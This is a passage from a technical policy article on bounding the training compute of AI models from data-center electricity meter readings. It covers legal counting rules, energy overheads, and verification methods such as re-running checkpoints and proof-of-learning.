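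The sum may also have to include earlier projects. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a developer who merges existing models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, to include the computing that produced those models. If two models each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model has a total of at least 1.2 × 10^25 and passes the European threshold, even if the merging used almost no electricity. The verifier would need meter readings from both earlier runs.

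Developers do move work between sites. Scientific American reports that Grok's training has moved to Colossus 2. If a model began training at Colossus 1 and finished at Colossus 2, the verifier would need ceilings for both. The magazine also reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, is renting capacity equivalent to about 325,000 chips across the two sites. When customers share a site, its ceiling still holds for each of them, since none can have used more than the whole site did, but the ceiling is less informative about each customer's use.

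To find missing work, the verifier has to examine the training records. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Baker and colleagues describe a test in which the verifier picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them to see whether the results match. The verifier can also check that the first checkpoint contained random numbers. If the model was already partly trained at that checkpoint, its earlier training must have happened somewhere else.

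These tests do not cover training data that another model generated at a different site. The developer could supply the program that produced such data. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have run only limited experiments on tests of this kind, and that someone may find new ways to fake the records.

Checking known sites cannot show that an operator has no undeclared ones. To detect those, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Employees of chip suppliers and other companies in the supply chain might also know of a hidden data center.

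### Operations that the law counts differently

The ceiling is an upper bound on the number of operations the hardware performed, but a law may count them differently. The European Commission says that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision", so a 4-bit floating-point operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. If the run used a narrower format, a ceiling calculated for 16-bit work could therefore be too low by a factor of two on an H100 and almost nine on a Rubin.

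California's law explicitly counts integer operations. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, and the guidelines' phrase "all operations" leaves unclear whether 8-bit integer operations count towards it. Including them is the safe choice, since it can only raise the ceiling.

Another possible mismatch comes from multiplications followed by additions, which chips usually perform as a single instruction. Each pair counts as two operations in datasheets and in the Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token. A verifier who counted instructions would therefore get half as many operations.

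Recomputation raises the number of operations the hardware performs above the number that legally counts. The usual formula assigns about two of its six operations to the forward pass, in which the model processes the data, and four to the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. If the chip discards all its activations and repeats the forward pass to recover them, it performs eight operations instead of six. The developer may still report six, because the guidelines exclude "recomputation of activations to save memory". At most three-quarters of the hardware operations in such a run would count as training compute.

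A verifier who knew that the whole run had worked this way could lower the example site's 16-bit ceiling on training compute from 1.1 × 10^27 to about 8 × 10^26. But the meter can't show how much recomputation took place, so without other evidence the verifier should assume there was none.

Some distinctions in the guidelines are unrelated to the hardware. A developer need not count the operations used to generate synthetic training data if the data is publicly accessible, so publishing the data could change the legal total. The developer also need not count computing used to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as the technology evolves.

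The ceiling remains valid despite these exclusions, because they only remove operations from the total. If the law and the verifier count every format alike, and the verifier includes every site and period involved, then

training compute ≤ hardware operations ≤ ceiling

The ceiling would not hold under a law that counted one hardware operation as more than one. For example, if a 16-bit operation counted as two 8-bit operations, a run of 10^27 16-bit operations would have a legal total of 2 × 10^27.

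The ceiling can also fail when a chip skips multiplications by zero. A developer who uses the six-operations formula may count the skipped operations, so the reported figure could be up to twice the number of operations the chip performed. The Commission's annex on training compute does not specify how to treat skipped operations. The verifier could ask which method the developer used, since developers are expected under the guidelines to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

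Even when the definitions match, a reported figure can be slightly above the ceiling without being false, because the guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported estimate. A developer who reported 1.5 × 10^27 operations could have performed as few as 1.05 × 10^27, which is below the example site's 16-bit ceiling. The report is inconsistent with the metered electricity use only if 70% of the reported figure is still above the ceiling.

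### Why a floor is easier to defeat

A floor on hardware operations does not give a floor on training compute. Even if a verifier could prove that a site performed at least 10^26 operations, all of them might have gone to answering customers' requests, and the training compute would then be zero. If they all belonged to one training run, the legal total could still be as low as 7.5 × 10^25, because full recomputation could account for the rest. To set a floor on training compute, the verifier would need evidence of what the operations were for.

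Ordinary waste, such as idle chips or inefficient cooling, can also make the true number of hardware operations lower than the estimated floor, but it doesn't make the ceiling wrong.

The true number of hardware operations can exceed the ceiling only if the site used more energy than the meter recorded or its chips use less energy per operation than the verifier assumed. Exceeding the example site's 16-bit ceiling by half through unmetered power alone would take at least 50 extra megawatts for 90 days, which is more than the output of two turbines of Southaven's average size. Inspectors can search for turbines, cables and unfamiliar chips, but to rule out waste they would have to know what every chip was doing throughout the period.

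## Where electricity goes without adding operations

At a real site, much of the energy included in the ceiling never reaches an AI chip, and the chips use energy while waiting as well as while calculating. The larger these losses are, the further the true number of operations is below the ceiling.

### Cooling and power conversion

Electricity passes through transformers, backup power supplies and distribution equipment before it reaches a server, and each stage turns some of it into heat. The cooling system uses more electricity to remove that heat and the much larger amount that the servers give off. The PUE covers both the electricity lost before it reaches the servers and the electricity used for cooling.

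In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a survey of about 500 large systems, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) cite an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centers in the United States in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centers. They estimate 1.10 for 2025, assuming the gap between the two averages has stayed the same. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the research group Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American electricity research institute, gives Google's average as 1.1 and says that the largest operators' AI data centers are typically below 1.3.

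At a PUE of 1.1, the example site would lose about 20 of its 216 GWh before the electricity reached any computing equipment. The loss would be 27 GWh at 1.14 and 50 GWh at 1.3.

A low PUE can hide some of the energy used for cooling, because the ratio counts everything a server draws as computing, including the power for its own fans. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) notes that NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server contains 12 fan modules. If an operator replaces them with liquid cooling supplied by the building, the PUE may rise even though the site uses less energy in total. Meters on the power distribution units also record the fans and chips together.

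### The rest of the server

An AI server also contains ordinary processors, memory, storage and network cards. NVIDIA rates one H100 at 700 watts and a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. For large clusters, EPRI raises this to about 1,500 watts per chip, which matches the 150 megawatts it gives for a site in Memphis with 100,000 H100s. At that rate, a 100-megawatt supply would run about 67,000 H100s, less than half of the 143,000 used to calculate the ceiling for the example site.

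A server's power rating shows how much power the wiring must be able to supply, and servers normally draw less. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) used rack meters to measure the power drawn by an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained the image classifier ResNet with two settings, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter language model, and ran stress tests designed to push the hardware to its limit.

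| Activity | Median power | Share of 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| ResNet, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Language model | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, AI chips only | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, AI chips and ordinary processors | 8.43 kW | 83% |

The highest power reading in any test was 8.48 kilowatts. In the stress test, loading the ordinary processors as well as the AI chips raised power draw by almost half a kilowatt without adding to the AI chips' work.

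The researchers did not report how the power divided between components, but the server's eight H100s are rated at 700 watts each, so they drew at most 5.6 of the 7.92 kilowatts that the server used while training the language model. The rest of the server therefore drew at least 2.3 kilowatts, or 29%. If the example site had a PUE of 1.14 and consisted entirely of such servers, about 189 of its 216 GWh would reach the servers and at most 134 GWh would reach the AI chips. This estimate covers one type of server doing one job, so a verifier could not use it to lower the ceiling.

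The share can be larger. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports average power for five generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, across the company's data centers. Subtracting the TPUs' power from the whole machine's leaves 39% to 55% for the host computer, depending on the generation. This share may be higher than the H100 server's partly because Google's averages include periods when the TPUs were doing little work but the host was still running.

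The 2024 measurements covered a single server. In their 2025 follow-up, Newkirk and colleagues added benchmark results from a commercial operator whose training runs used up to 64 H100 servers. The combined data contained 116,646 power readings from nine training runs. The highest average was 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 76% of the rating. The researchers then fitted a formula to the averages:

average server power = idle power + extra power × log x ÷ (α + log x)

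Here x is the number of operations each server performs in one training step, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. For language models, idle power is 1.86 kilowatts and the fitted extra power is 6.89 kilowatts. Energy estimates from this formula were wrong by about 11% on average, compared with 37% for estimates based on the rating of the whole server and 27% for those based on the rating of the chips alone.

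A verifier could use the formula to help predict the electricity use of a known training run, but not to calculate the number of operations from the electricity used. The formula takes the number of operations in a step as its input and does not include how long the step takes. For heavy workloads, power also barely changes with the number of operations. Two of the language-model runs drew 7.79 and 7.73 kilowatts per server, although one performed about 2,600 times as many operations per server in each step as the other. The researchers also left out the ResNet run with 512 images at a time, because its chips spent too much time waiting for memory. The accuracy they report is for efficient training, which a verifier cannot assume.

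### Idle chips

Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings of an idle A100's power draw, which ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. The readings covered five conditions: before any program had opened the chip, with a program open, with data also loaded, immediately after heavy work, and after a minute's rest. The draw was highest immediately after the heavy work, then fell from 96.2 to 76.5 watts over five consecutive readings as the chip settled.

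The range runs from 16% to 24% of the A100's maximum power. The chip's own sensor supplied the readings, and the researchers allowed for a 5% error, which widens the range to 59.8 to 101 watts.

A whole H100 server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, equivalent to 232 watts per chip and 23% of what the same server drew while training the language model. Over 90 days, one idle server would use about 4,000 kilowatt-hours. If half of a site's servers trained at 7.92 kilowatts each and the other half sat idle throughout, the idle half would use 19% of the servers' energy and do none of the training.

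Schneider and colleagues cite a much higher proportion for Google's machines, which draw about 60% of their average power when idle. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 60% is a share of the fleet's average power, which already includes quiet periods, while the 23% is a share of the power a server draws when almost fully loaded.

### Chips waiting for memory

A chip can register as busy while doing very little arithmetic. During training, it processes a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, applies the adjustment and moves on to the next batch. The number of examples in a batch is the batch size.

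In each step, the chip has to fetch the parameters from its main memory and later write back the adjusted values, whether the batch contains one example or 128. With a large batch, the chip uses each parameter in many multiplications per fetch, and the speed of its arithmetic circuits limits how fast the step runs. Engineers call this kind of work compute-bound. With a very small batch, the work is memory-bound, because the chip finishes the few multiplications quickly and then waits for more data.

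To see how power changes between the two, Enskat and Wiesner carried out almost 3,000 training runs, each on a single chip, for *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026). They tested six chip models, five from NVIDIA and one from AMD, with three language model families, three number formats, seven batch sizes from 1 to 128, and two text lengths. They repeated each combination four times. For every run, they recorded the power draw and the MFU, which is the share of the chip's rated peak used for useful computation.

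When the batch size fell from 128 to 1, the A100's average MFU fell from 28.1% to 0.4%, but its power draw fell only from 307 to 189 watts. Each useful operation therefore took roughly 40 times as much energy. In 16-bit work, 0.4% of the A100's peak is about 1.2 trillion operations per second. Even at 2.19 pJ per operation, the highest 16-bit figure that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100, the arithmetic would use less than 3 of the 189 watts.

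The other chips behaved similarly. On NVIDIA's L4, a small chip intended for running finished models, MFU fell from 22.3% to 0.5%, while power fell only from 70 to 63 watts. A meter accurate to within 10% could not distinguish the two cases, although the chip did more than 40 times as much useful work in the first.

Memory may not explain the whole drop. At a batch size of 1, the NVIDIA chips' own readings showed them running a program only about half the time, so they may also have been waiting for instructions from the server's ordinary processor. Either way, the chips used a large share of their normal power while doing almost no useful arithmetic. The power readings came from the chips' own sensors, which agreed closely with an external meter on the two models the researchers checked.

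Enskat and Wiesner also found that power rises in a nearly straight line with MFU when the chip, number format and batch size are fixed. MFU then predicted power draw to within about 1%. When they fitted one line per chip across all formats and batch sizes, the error rose to around 10%. A verifier estimating operations from power would need to know the format and batch size, which a meter does not measure.

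In complete training runs at Brookhaven, Latif and colleagues trained the same ResNet model on the same images for the same number of passes, changing only the batch size. With 4,096 images at a time, training took a little over five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. With 512 at a time, the server drew less power but took almost 27 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. Both runs did essentially the same arithmetic, so the fourfold difference in electricity use came from the batch size.

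A developer paying for a large training run will normally use large batches to avoid this kind of waste. But a site that answers customers' requests may do a lot of memory-bound work in normal operation, because a language model produces its answers one token at a time and the chip has to read the parameters again for each token. Operators can process several customers' requests together so that each reading of the parameters is used for all of them, but how well this works depends on how many requests arrive.

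### Chips waiting for each other

Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Each chip then calculates a gradient, a list of how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error. Before the next step begins, the chips must average their gradients over the network so that all the copies stay identical. If one chip or network link is slow, all the other chips wait.

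Many models are too large for a single chip's memory. One solution, sharded data parallelism, is to divide the parameters among the chips and have each chip fetch the ones it lacks from the others as it needs them. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) found that with this method, communication becomes the main limit on speed in large runs. The problem gets worse as operators add chips and move to newer generations. A faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting unless the network improves at the same rate.

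Another solution is a pipeline, in which each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. The last chip has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first chip runs out of work before the last one finishes. To shorten these gaps, developers cut each batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. If all the stages take equally long,

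share of time each chip is busy = pieces ÷ (pieces + stages − 1)

With four stages and an undivided batch, each chip is busy 25% of the time. Splitting the batch into 12 pieces raises this to 80%.

Benchmark results in the data that Newkirk and colleagues collected give an idea of the energy cost. The operator fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters to the same standard of quality on one, eight and 64 servers:

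| Servers | Batch size | Average power per server | Duration | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.78 kW | 30 minutes | 3.39 kWh |
| 8 | 8 | 7.73 kW | about 5 minutes | 5.43 kWh |
| 64 | 64 | 5.91 kW | about 2 minutes | 12.10 kWh |

The runs on one and eight servers had the same batch size and the same target, so they should have needed about the same number of operations, but the run on eight servers used 60% more energy. Communication accounts for only part of the increase, because starting up takes a larger share of a five-minute run than of a half-hour one. The run on 64 servers used even more energy, but its larger batch may have changed the number of operations it needed.

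Waiting does not always reduce power draw. Average power per server was higher on eight servers than on one, and a GPT-3 run on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kilowatts per server, close to the highest average in the collection. EPRI reports that most large training runs achieve 30% to 40% of the chips' rated speed, and cites an estimate that AI servers draw around 70% of their rated power on average. It expects higher utilization to increase power use only slightly.

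### Failures and restarts

With thousands of chips working in step, a single fault can stop the whole run. The developer then replaces or bypasses the faulty part, loads the most recent checkpoint and repeats the work done since that checkpoint. If failures happen at random, the average loss is

time lost per failure = half the interval between checkpoints + time to restart

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every hour, fails once a day and takes 15 minutes to restart. It loses an average of 45 minutes a day, or about 3% of its time. For 30 of those minutes, the chips repeat earlier work at full power. The ceiling covers these repeated hardware operations, but an estimate based on the model's parameters and training tokens would leave them out. During the other 15 minutes, the servers are on but not training.

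Servers draw considerable power during initialization, though less than during training. In one run in Newkirk and colleagues' data, eight servers training ResNet each drew about 2.5 kilowatts during initialization and about 5.8 kilowatts once training was under way.

How much a real site loses depends on its failure rate, which the operator knows but the verifier usually does not. Google's figures for energy per operation do not help estimate this loss, because Schneider and colleagues chose not to correct them for work wasted through unreliability. The correction would have required detailed records of failed jobs.

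### Loads that keep the power steady

The waiting described above causes trouble for the electricity grid because the chips in a training run work in step and so stop at the same time. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chips' power can swing from peak to idle within milliseconds while they exchange data, save a checkpoint, start up or shut down. Newkirk and colleagues estimate from their measurements that a cluster of 80,000 chips would produce swings of about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds, or 300 watts per chip.

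Such swings can damage transformers and generators. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), training can also cause slower swings, in which demand rises and falls by tens of megawatts once every 1 to 20 seconds. Large generators on a grid naturally swing slightly against one another at similar rates, and demand that rises and falls in time with them can make their swings larger.

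One remedy is to run dummy calculations on the chips while they wait. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that does this on a large cluster of Blackwell chips, starting the calculations when power is about to dip. The calculations use only numbers generated inside the chip's registers, the small stores next to its arithmetic circuits, so they take up no cache or main memory. The software also monitors its own delays. If a delay suggests that the dummy work is competing with the training, the software frees that part of the chip. The paper reports that this completely removed the power pulses caused by training.

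The extra energy depends on how deep the dips are and how long they last. If dips of 300 watts per chip took up a tenth of the time, filling them completely would add an average of 30 watts per chip. For 80,000 chips, that would be 2.4 megawatts, or about 5 GWh over 90 days.

Like the work repeated after a failure, dummy calculations are hardware operations that add nothing to the training compute. They also hide pauses in training from the power record. The example site could draw a steady 100 megawatts even if its chips regularly stopped training to wait for data. If the chips ran no dummy calculations, a verifier with a fast enough meter could see the dips in power and estimate how long the chips spent waiting.

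Some operators can avoid burning energy in this way. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists power smoothing by the chips and energy storage in the racks as alternatives to changing the software. Jensen and colleagues built a system that uses storage and filtering equipment in each rack, and they say it smooths the draw without wasting energy. They have tested it on a 10-kilowatt prototype, which is far less power than a full rack of current AI chips draws. A steady power draw could therefore come from dummy calculations or from batteries, and a verifier would have to inspect the site to find out which.

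### The combined effect

Google has rare data on these losses across a working fleet. It measured both the energy its TPU machines used and the number of floating-point operations they performed. Schneider and colleagues report that the machines used between 0.86 and 2.53 kilowatt-hours per 10^18 operations, depending on the chip generation, or 3.1 to 9.1 picojoules per operation.

The TPU v6e, which has the lowest figure, is rated at 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A machine with eight of these chips drew 2,173 watts on average. If the chips had run at their rated speed on that power, each operation would have taken only 0.30 pJ. The real fleet used about ten times as much per operation. The same calculation for the other four generations gives ratios between five and ten.

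These averages cover all kinds of work, including experiments and answering users' requests. They include cooling but not network equipment outside the machines. A site devoted to one large training run would probably do better. Google's figures also come from counters inside its own machines, which a verifier could not independently check.

The next table lists a size for each loss. The losses overlap because a chip waiting for memory also draws its idle power. Adding or multiplying them would therefore count some energy twice.

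| Loss | Size | Constant or variable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power conversion | 9% to 23% of the site's electricity, at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 | Varies with the cooling system, the weather and the servers' heat |
| Processors, memory, fans and network cards in the server | At least 29% of the power of a busy H100 server; 39% to 55% for the host computers in Google's TPU fleet | Partly constant; fans and processors vary with the workload |
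| Idle power | 62.9 to 96.2 W for an A100; 1.86 kW for an eight-chip H100 server | Roughly constant once the chip has settled, but depends on the state in which the operator leaves it |
| Waiting for memory | About 40 times the energy per useful operation on an A100 at batch size 1 compared with 128; four times the energy for the same ResNet training | Varies with the workload |
| Waiting for other chips | Up to 60% more energy for the same fine-tuning on eight servers instead of one | Varies with the workload and usually grows with the number of chips |
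| Failures and restarts | About 3% of running time, assuming one failure a day and hourly checkpoints | Varies with the hardware's reliability and the operator's procedures |
| Dummy calculations to steady the power | Up to about 300 W per chip during a dip | Varies with the workload; absent if the site uses batteries instead |

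## Trying to set a floor

A regulator who wants to prove that an operator passed a compute threshold needs a floor. With energy data alone, the floor is zero, because overhead could account for the entire meter reading. To get a higher floor, the regulator has to add assumptions about the site or find other evidence of the computing.

### Known chips and a known overhead

Suppose the verifier has inspected the chips and knows the most energy that the site could have spent on overhead. The floor is then

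floor = (metered energy − highest possible overhead) ÷ highest energy per operation

The risks are the reverse of those for a ceiling. A floor can be too high if some metered electricity never reached a chip, because it heated a building, supplied a neighbour or was still in a battery at the end of the period. The verifier has to count all of this electricity as overhead. Unmetered turbines do not matter, since extra electricity can only add operations.

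Strictly, the divisor should be the marginal energy per operation. Using the average instead gives a lower result, which would make a ceiling false, but a floor would still hold.

The harder problem is finding a highest energy per operation. The highest figure that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100 was 19.5 pJ, for matrix multiplications that kept the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The training runs of Enskat and Wiesner, which varied the batch size, included far less efficient work. The A100's rated 16-bit speed is 312 trillion operations per second, which converts their results as follows:

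| Batch size | MFU | Useful operations per second | Power | Energy per useful operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2 trillion | 189 W | about 150 pJ |
| 128 | 28.1% | 88 trillion | 307 W | about 3.5 pJ |

The figures are rough because they average over three number formats. One of these, the 32-bit format, has a rated speed half as high, so both energies per operation would double if every run had used it.

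A floor based on 19.5 pJ would have been false for the runs with a batch size of 1. Kimpson and colleagues put an A100's overhead at no more than 101 watts, which leaves at least 88 of the 189 watts. Dividing 88 watts by 19.5 pJ gives a floor of 4.5 trillion operations per second, almost four times the number of useful operations the chip performed. MFU leaves out repeated work, but the floor would hold only if repeats made up more than 70% of all operations.

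Raising the divisor to 150 pJ would not make the floor safe either. Enskat and Wiesner expect some workloads to do even less arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches, for example when a language model writes its answers token by token. A program that only copies data within memory draws power but performs no floating-point operations. Energy per operation therefore has no upper limit, and the only safe floor is zero.

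For a whole site, the energy assumed per operation can determine whether the estimate exceeds a regulatory threshold. If the example site contained A100s and 90 of its 216 GWh reached them, the estimate would be about 2 × 10^24 operations at 150 pJ per operation, a fifth of the European threshold, and about 9 × 10^25 at 3.5 pJ, nine times the threshold.

The verifier could narrow this range by proving which program ran, its number format and its batch size. But a verifier who knows that much can count the operations in each training step, and then needs only the number of steps to calculate the total.

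### Assuming an efficient operator

Baker and colleagues warn that physical measurements are hard to convert into the number of operations a chip performs per second. They cite utilization figures from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. One way to handle this range is to assume that the operator gets as many useful operations from its chips as the site's power supply and cooling allow.

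Analysts often make a similar assumption when a developer publishes few details. In one worked example, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of iGPT-L, an image model, from a statement that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI multiplies that time by the V100's rated speed and an assumed utilization of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

With a meter reading, the analyst has to estimate the number of chips as well. For the example site, assuming that it contains H100s:

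1. Divide the mean draw of 100 megawatts by an assumed PUE of 1.2, which leaves about 83 megawatts for computing equipment.
2. Divide by the power of all the computing equipment per chip. Pilz and colleagues put this at 2.03 times the chip's rated power, or about 1,420 watts for an H100. The result is about 59,000 chips.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, an assumed MFU of 40%, and the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days.

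The estimate is 1.8 × 10^26 operations, about a sixth of the site's 16-bit ceiling. It depends directly on the assumed MFU:

| Assumed MFU | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 90% | 4.1 × 10^26 |

*For 59,000 H100s running throughout the period.*

At the typical MFU of 20% to 60%, the site would have passed 10^25 operations many times over. It would have passed California's 10^26 threshold only if the MFU was above about 22%. But the meter reading cannot rule out an MFU of 1%, so the rows in the table are all estimates, not floors. The operations may also have gone into training several models, or none.

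The number of chips is uncertain too, because the multiplier from Pilz and colleagues gives theoretical peak draw, not average draw. If the equipment averaged 76% of its rated power, a mean draw of 100 megawatts would imply about 77,000 chips, and the estimate at 40% MFU would rise to 2.4 × 10^26.

Honest operators also have good reasons to run chips below maximum efficiency. Baker and colleagues give the example of a service that gives up some throughput to answer its users faster. They think it may be possible to model a chip's energy efficiency accurately for any one kind of work. The verifier might then have a list of possible totals, with one number of operations if the chips were training a model and another if they were answering requests. The operator would have to produce results that match one of these totals.

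### Whether waste is too expensive

One argument for treating the estimate as a floor is that nobody would buy so many chips and then waste them. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, the 59,000 chips at the example site would have cost about $2.1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, that comes to roughly $130 million for 90 days. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $17 million.

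These costs make it unlikely that a commercial operator would leave the whole site idle for three months, but they are much weaker evidence against moderate waste. A drop in MFU from 40% to 20% would halve the number of operations and take the estimate below California's threshold. Poor software or small batches could cause such a drop without any intent to deceive. If regulators accused an operator of passing the threshold, the operator could offer that explanation, and the meter reading would be consistent with it.

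Cost is an even weaker guarantee against a state that wants to mislead an inspector. A government might consider $150 million a reasonable price. If it had already bought the chips and had no better use for them, it would only have to pay for the electricity.

Using a lot of electricity can also be profitable without any AI work. Pearl is a cryptocurrency network that pays its participants, called miners, to multiply matrices. Its promoters present this as useful AI computing. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that the most widely used mining software appears to contain no code for running AI models. The miners in the study had hardware that could run such models but used it only to multiply matrices. At a price of $0.76 per coin, mining was marginally profitable on cheap chips.

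Tom's Hardware reports that the study estimated the network's size as equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming chips, drawing 112 megawatts and producing "zero useful AI computation". That is slightly more power than the example site draws, although the chips belong to many owners. Pearl's miners perform an enormous number of operations, so the case does not disprove a floor on hardware operations, but it shows that a 100-megawatt draw is poor evidence of AI training, even when the chips are busy and their owners want to make money.

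### Experiments on estimating operations from power

Two experiments in 2026 tested how closely power readings can track the number of operations under favourable conditions. In both, the same researcher ran small programs that imitate the training of a language model, and calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices. The researcher then used some of the runs to fit a version of the basic equation with typical values:

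estimated operations = (energy above idle − fixed overhead) ÷ typical energy per operation

Some versions also subtracted energy for moving data. The fitted equation then predicted the number of operations in the remaining runs.

The first experiment, in July, used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with an NVIDIA chip and a maximum draw of 25 watts. The researcher repeatedly divided 21 workloads at random into 14 for fitting and 7 for testing. The mean error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions at least one of the seven estimates was wrong by more than 10%. All the workloads used 32-bit numbers.

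The second, in September, used two linked V100s, which are older data-center chips, and 88 workloads with 16-bit numbers. Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding readings of memory activity and of traffic between the two chips raised the median error to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all the readings and the length of each run had a median error of 10.4%. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

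An estimate is a valid floor unless it is too high, which happens when chips use more energy per operation than in the workloads the researcher used for fitting.

Both experiments largely excluded that case. The researcher included only workloads with an average GPU utilization of at least 80%, reasoning that a developer would want to use its chips fully. GPU utilization is the share of time the chip is running any program, even one that is waiting for data. Enskat and Wiesner found utilization of only 40% to 55% on NVIDIA chips at a batch size of 1. The 80% rule would therefore have excluded runs like those that took about 150 pJ per operation on the A100. Each experiment also kept the number format fixed, which removed another large source of variation.

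The rule would not work on every chip. On AMD's MI210, the reading was 100% at every batch size, including 1, where the MFU was 1.2%. A verifier who applied the rule to that chip would accept the most wasteful runs along with the efficient ones.

Estimates can go badly wrong outside the efficient range. When Enskat and Wiesner fitted a single straight line between MFU and power for each chip, the line underestimated the power draw at a batch size of 1 by 70 to 120 watts on the data-center chips. A verifier using such a line to estimate operations from power would count those extra watts as arithmetic the chip never did. The 12.9% error therefore applies to efficient work of a known type. Subtracting 12.9%, or even twice that, from an estimate for an unknown site would not make it a floor.

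Electrical measurements can help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current that a chip draws to distinguish training from idling and from answering requests. Evidence that chips were training could rule out that they sat idle, but the number of operations would still be unknown because the energy per operation would be unknown.

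### Re-running samples of the work

A verifier can use evidence from the work itself, rather than an energy measurement, to set a floor on the computing done. One source of this evidence is the test in which the verifier repeats the training between randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier could also re-run a random sample of the requests a model answered, or part of a physics simulation from one saved state to the next.

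A small sample can support a claim about the whole. If a share f of the declared work is false, and repeating a false part always exposes it, the chance that n random samples all miss it is

(1 − f)^n

If 6% of the declared work is false, the chance that all 50 samples match is below 5%. If they do all match, the verifier can therefore be about 95% confident that at least 94% of the declared work is genuine. For an operator that declared 1.8 × 10^26 operations in parts of equal size, the floor would be about 1.7 × 10^26.

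The number of operations in each part comes from the model's mathematics or from counters on the machine that repeats the work. Recomputation does not make this floor wrong. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the declared run is 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The floor of 10^25 is still true, although it leaves out a third of the hardware operations.

The weak point is the assumption that repeating a false part always exposes it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways an operator could exaggerate its computing, such as declaring the same work more than once or submitting a program with calculations that affect nothing and that its chips never carried out. The verifier can look for duplicates and require intermediate results to match as well as final ones. Finding calculations that serve no purpose appears harder because it requires reliably analyzing the operator's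 code.

An operator could also join the records of different training runs and present them as a single run. Only the few steps at the joins would fail to match, so a random sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every part of the record with a test that takes little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

Even a perfect match shows only that somebody once did the computing, not that it was done at the example site during the 90 days. To establish the earliest possible date, the verifier could supply a random value that the work must incorporate, since nobody could produce the results before receiving it. Linking the work to a site requires further evidence, such as the sealed network equipment or staff interviews that inspectors might use for other purposes.

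### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues formalized re-running for AI training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer logs checkpoints, the data used in each step, and the settings that determine how the parameters change. The log is meant to prove that the developer did the computing needed to reach the final parameters. The verifier checks it by re-running some of the steps and measuring the distance between the resulting parameters and those in the next logged checkpoint.

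Chips can round numbers or order additions slightly differently from one run to the next, so the distance is rarely zero and the verifier has to accept any result within a tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may fall within that tolerance. A successful check therefore shows that the next checkpoint is plausible but does not prove that the logged step produced it.

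The method assumes that faking a log takes at least as much computing as training the model. If someone finds a way to create a passing log with less computing, the proof no longer gives a floor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites research showing "systemic vulnerabilities" in proof-of-learning, and explains that fixing them depends on a better understanding of how training works. For now, a valid log is useful evidence of training, but it sets a floor only if nobody has found such a shortcut.

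### Proofs of useful work

Cryptocurrencies offer another way to prove that computing took place. Bitcoin miners repeat a simple calculation on random inputs until they find a rare result that anyone can check quickly. Since each attempt has a tiny, known chance of success, the number of rare results indicates how many attempts the miners made. The calculation has no other purpose. A proof of useful work is meant to provide the same evidence from computing that somebody wanted to do anyway.

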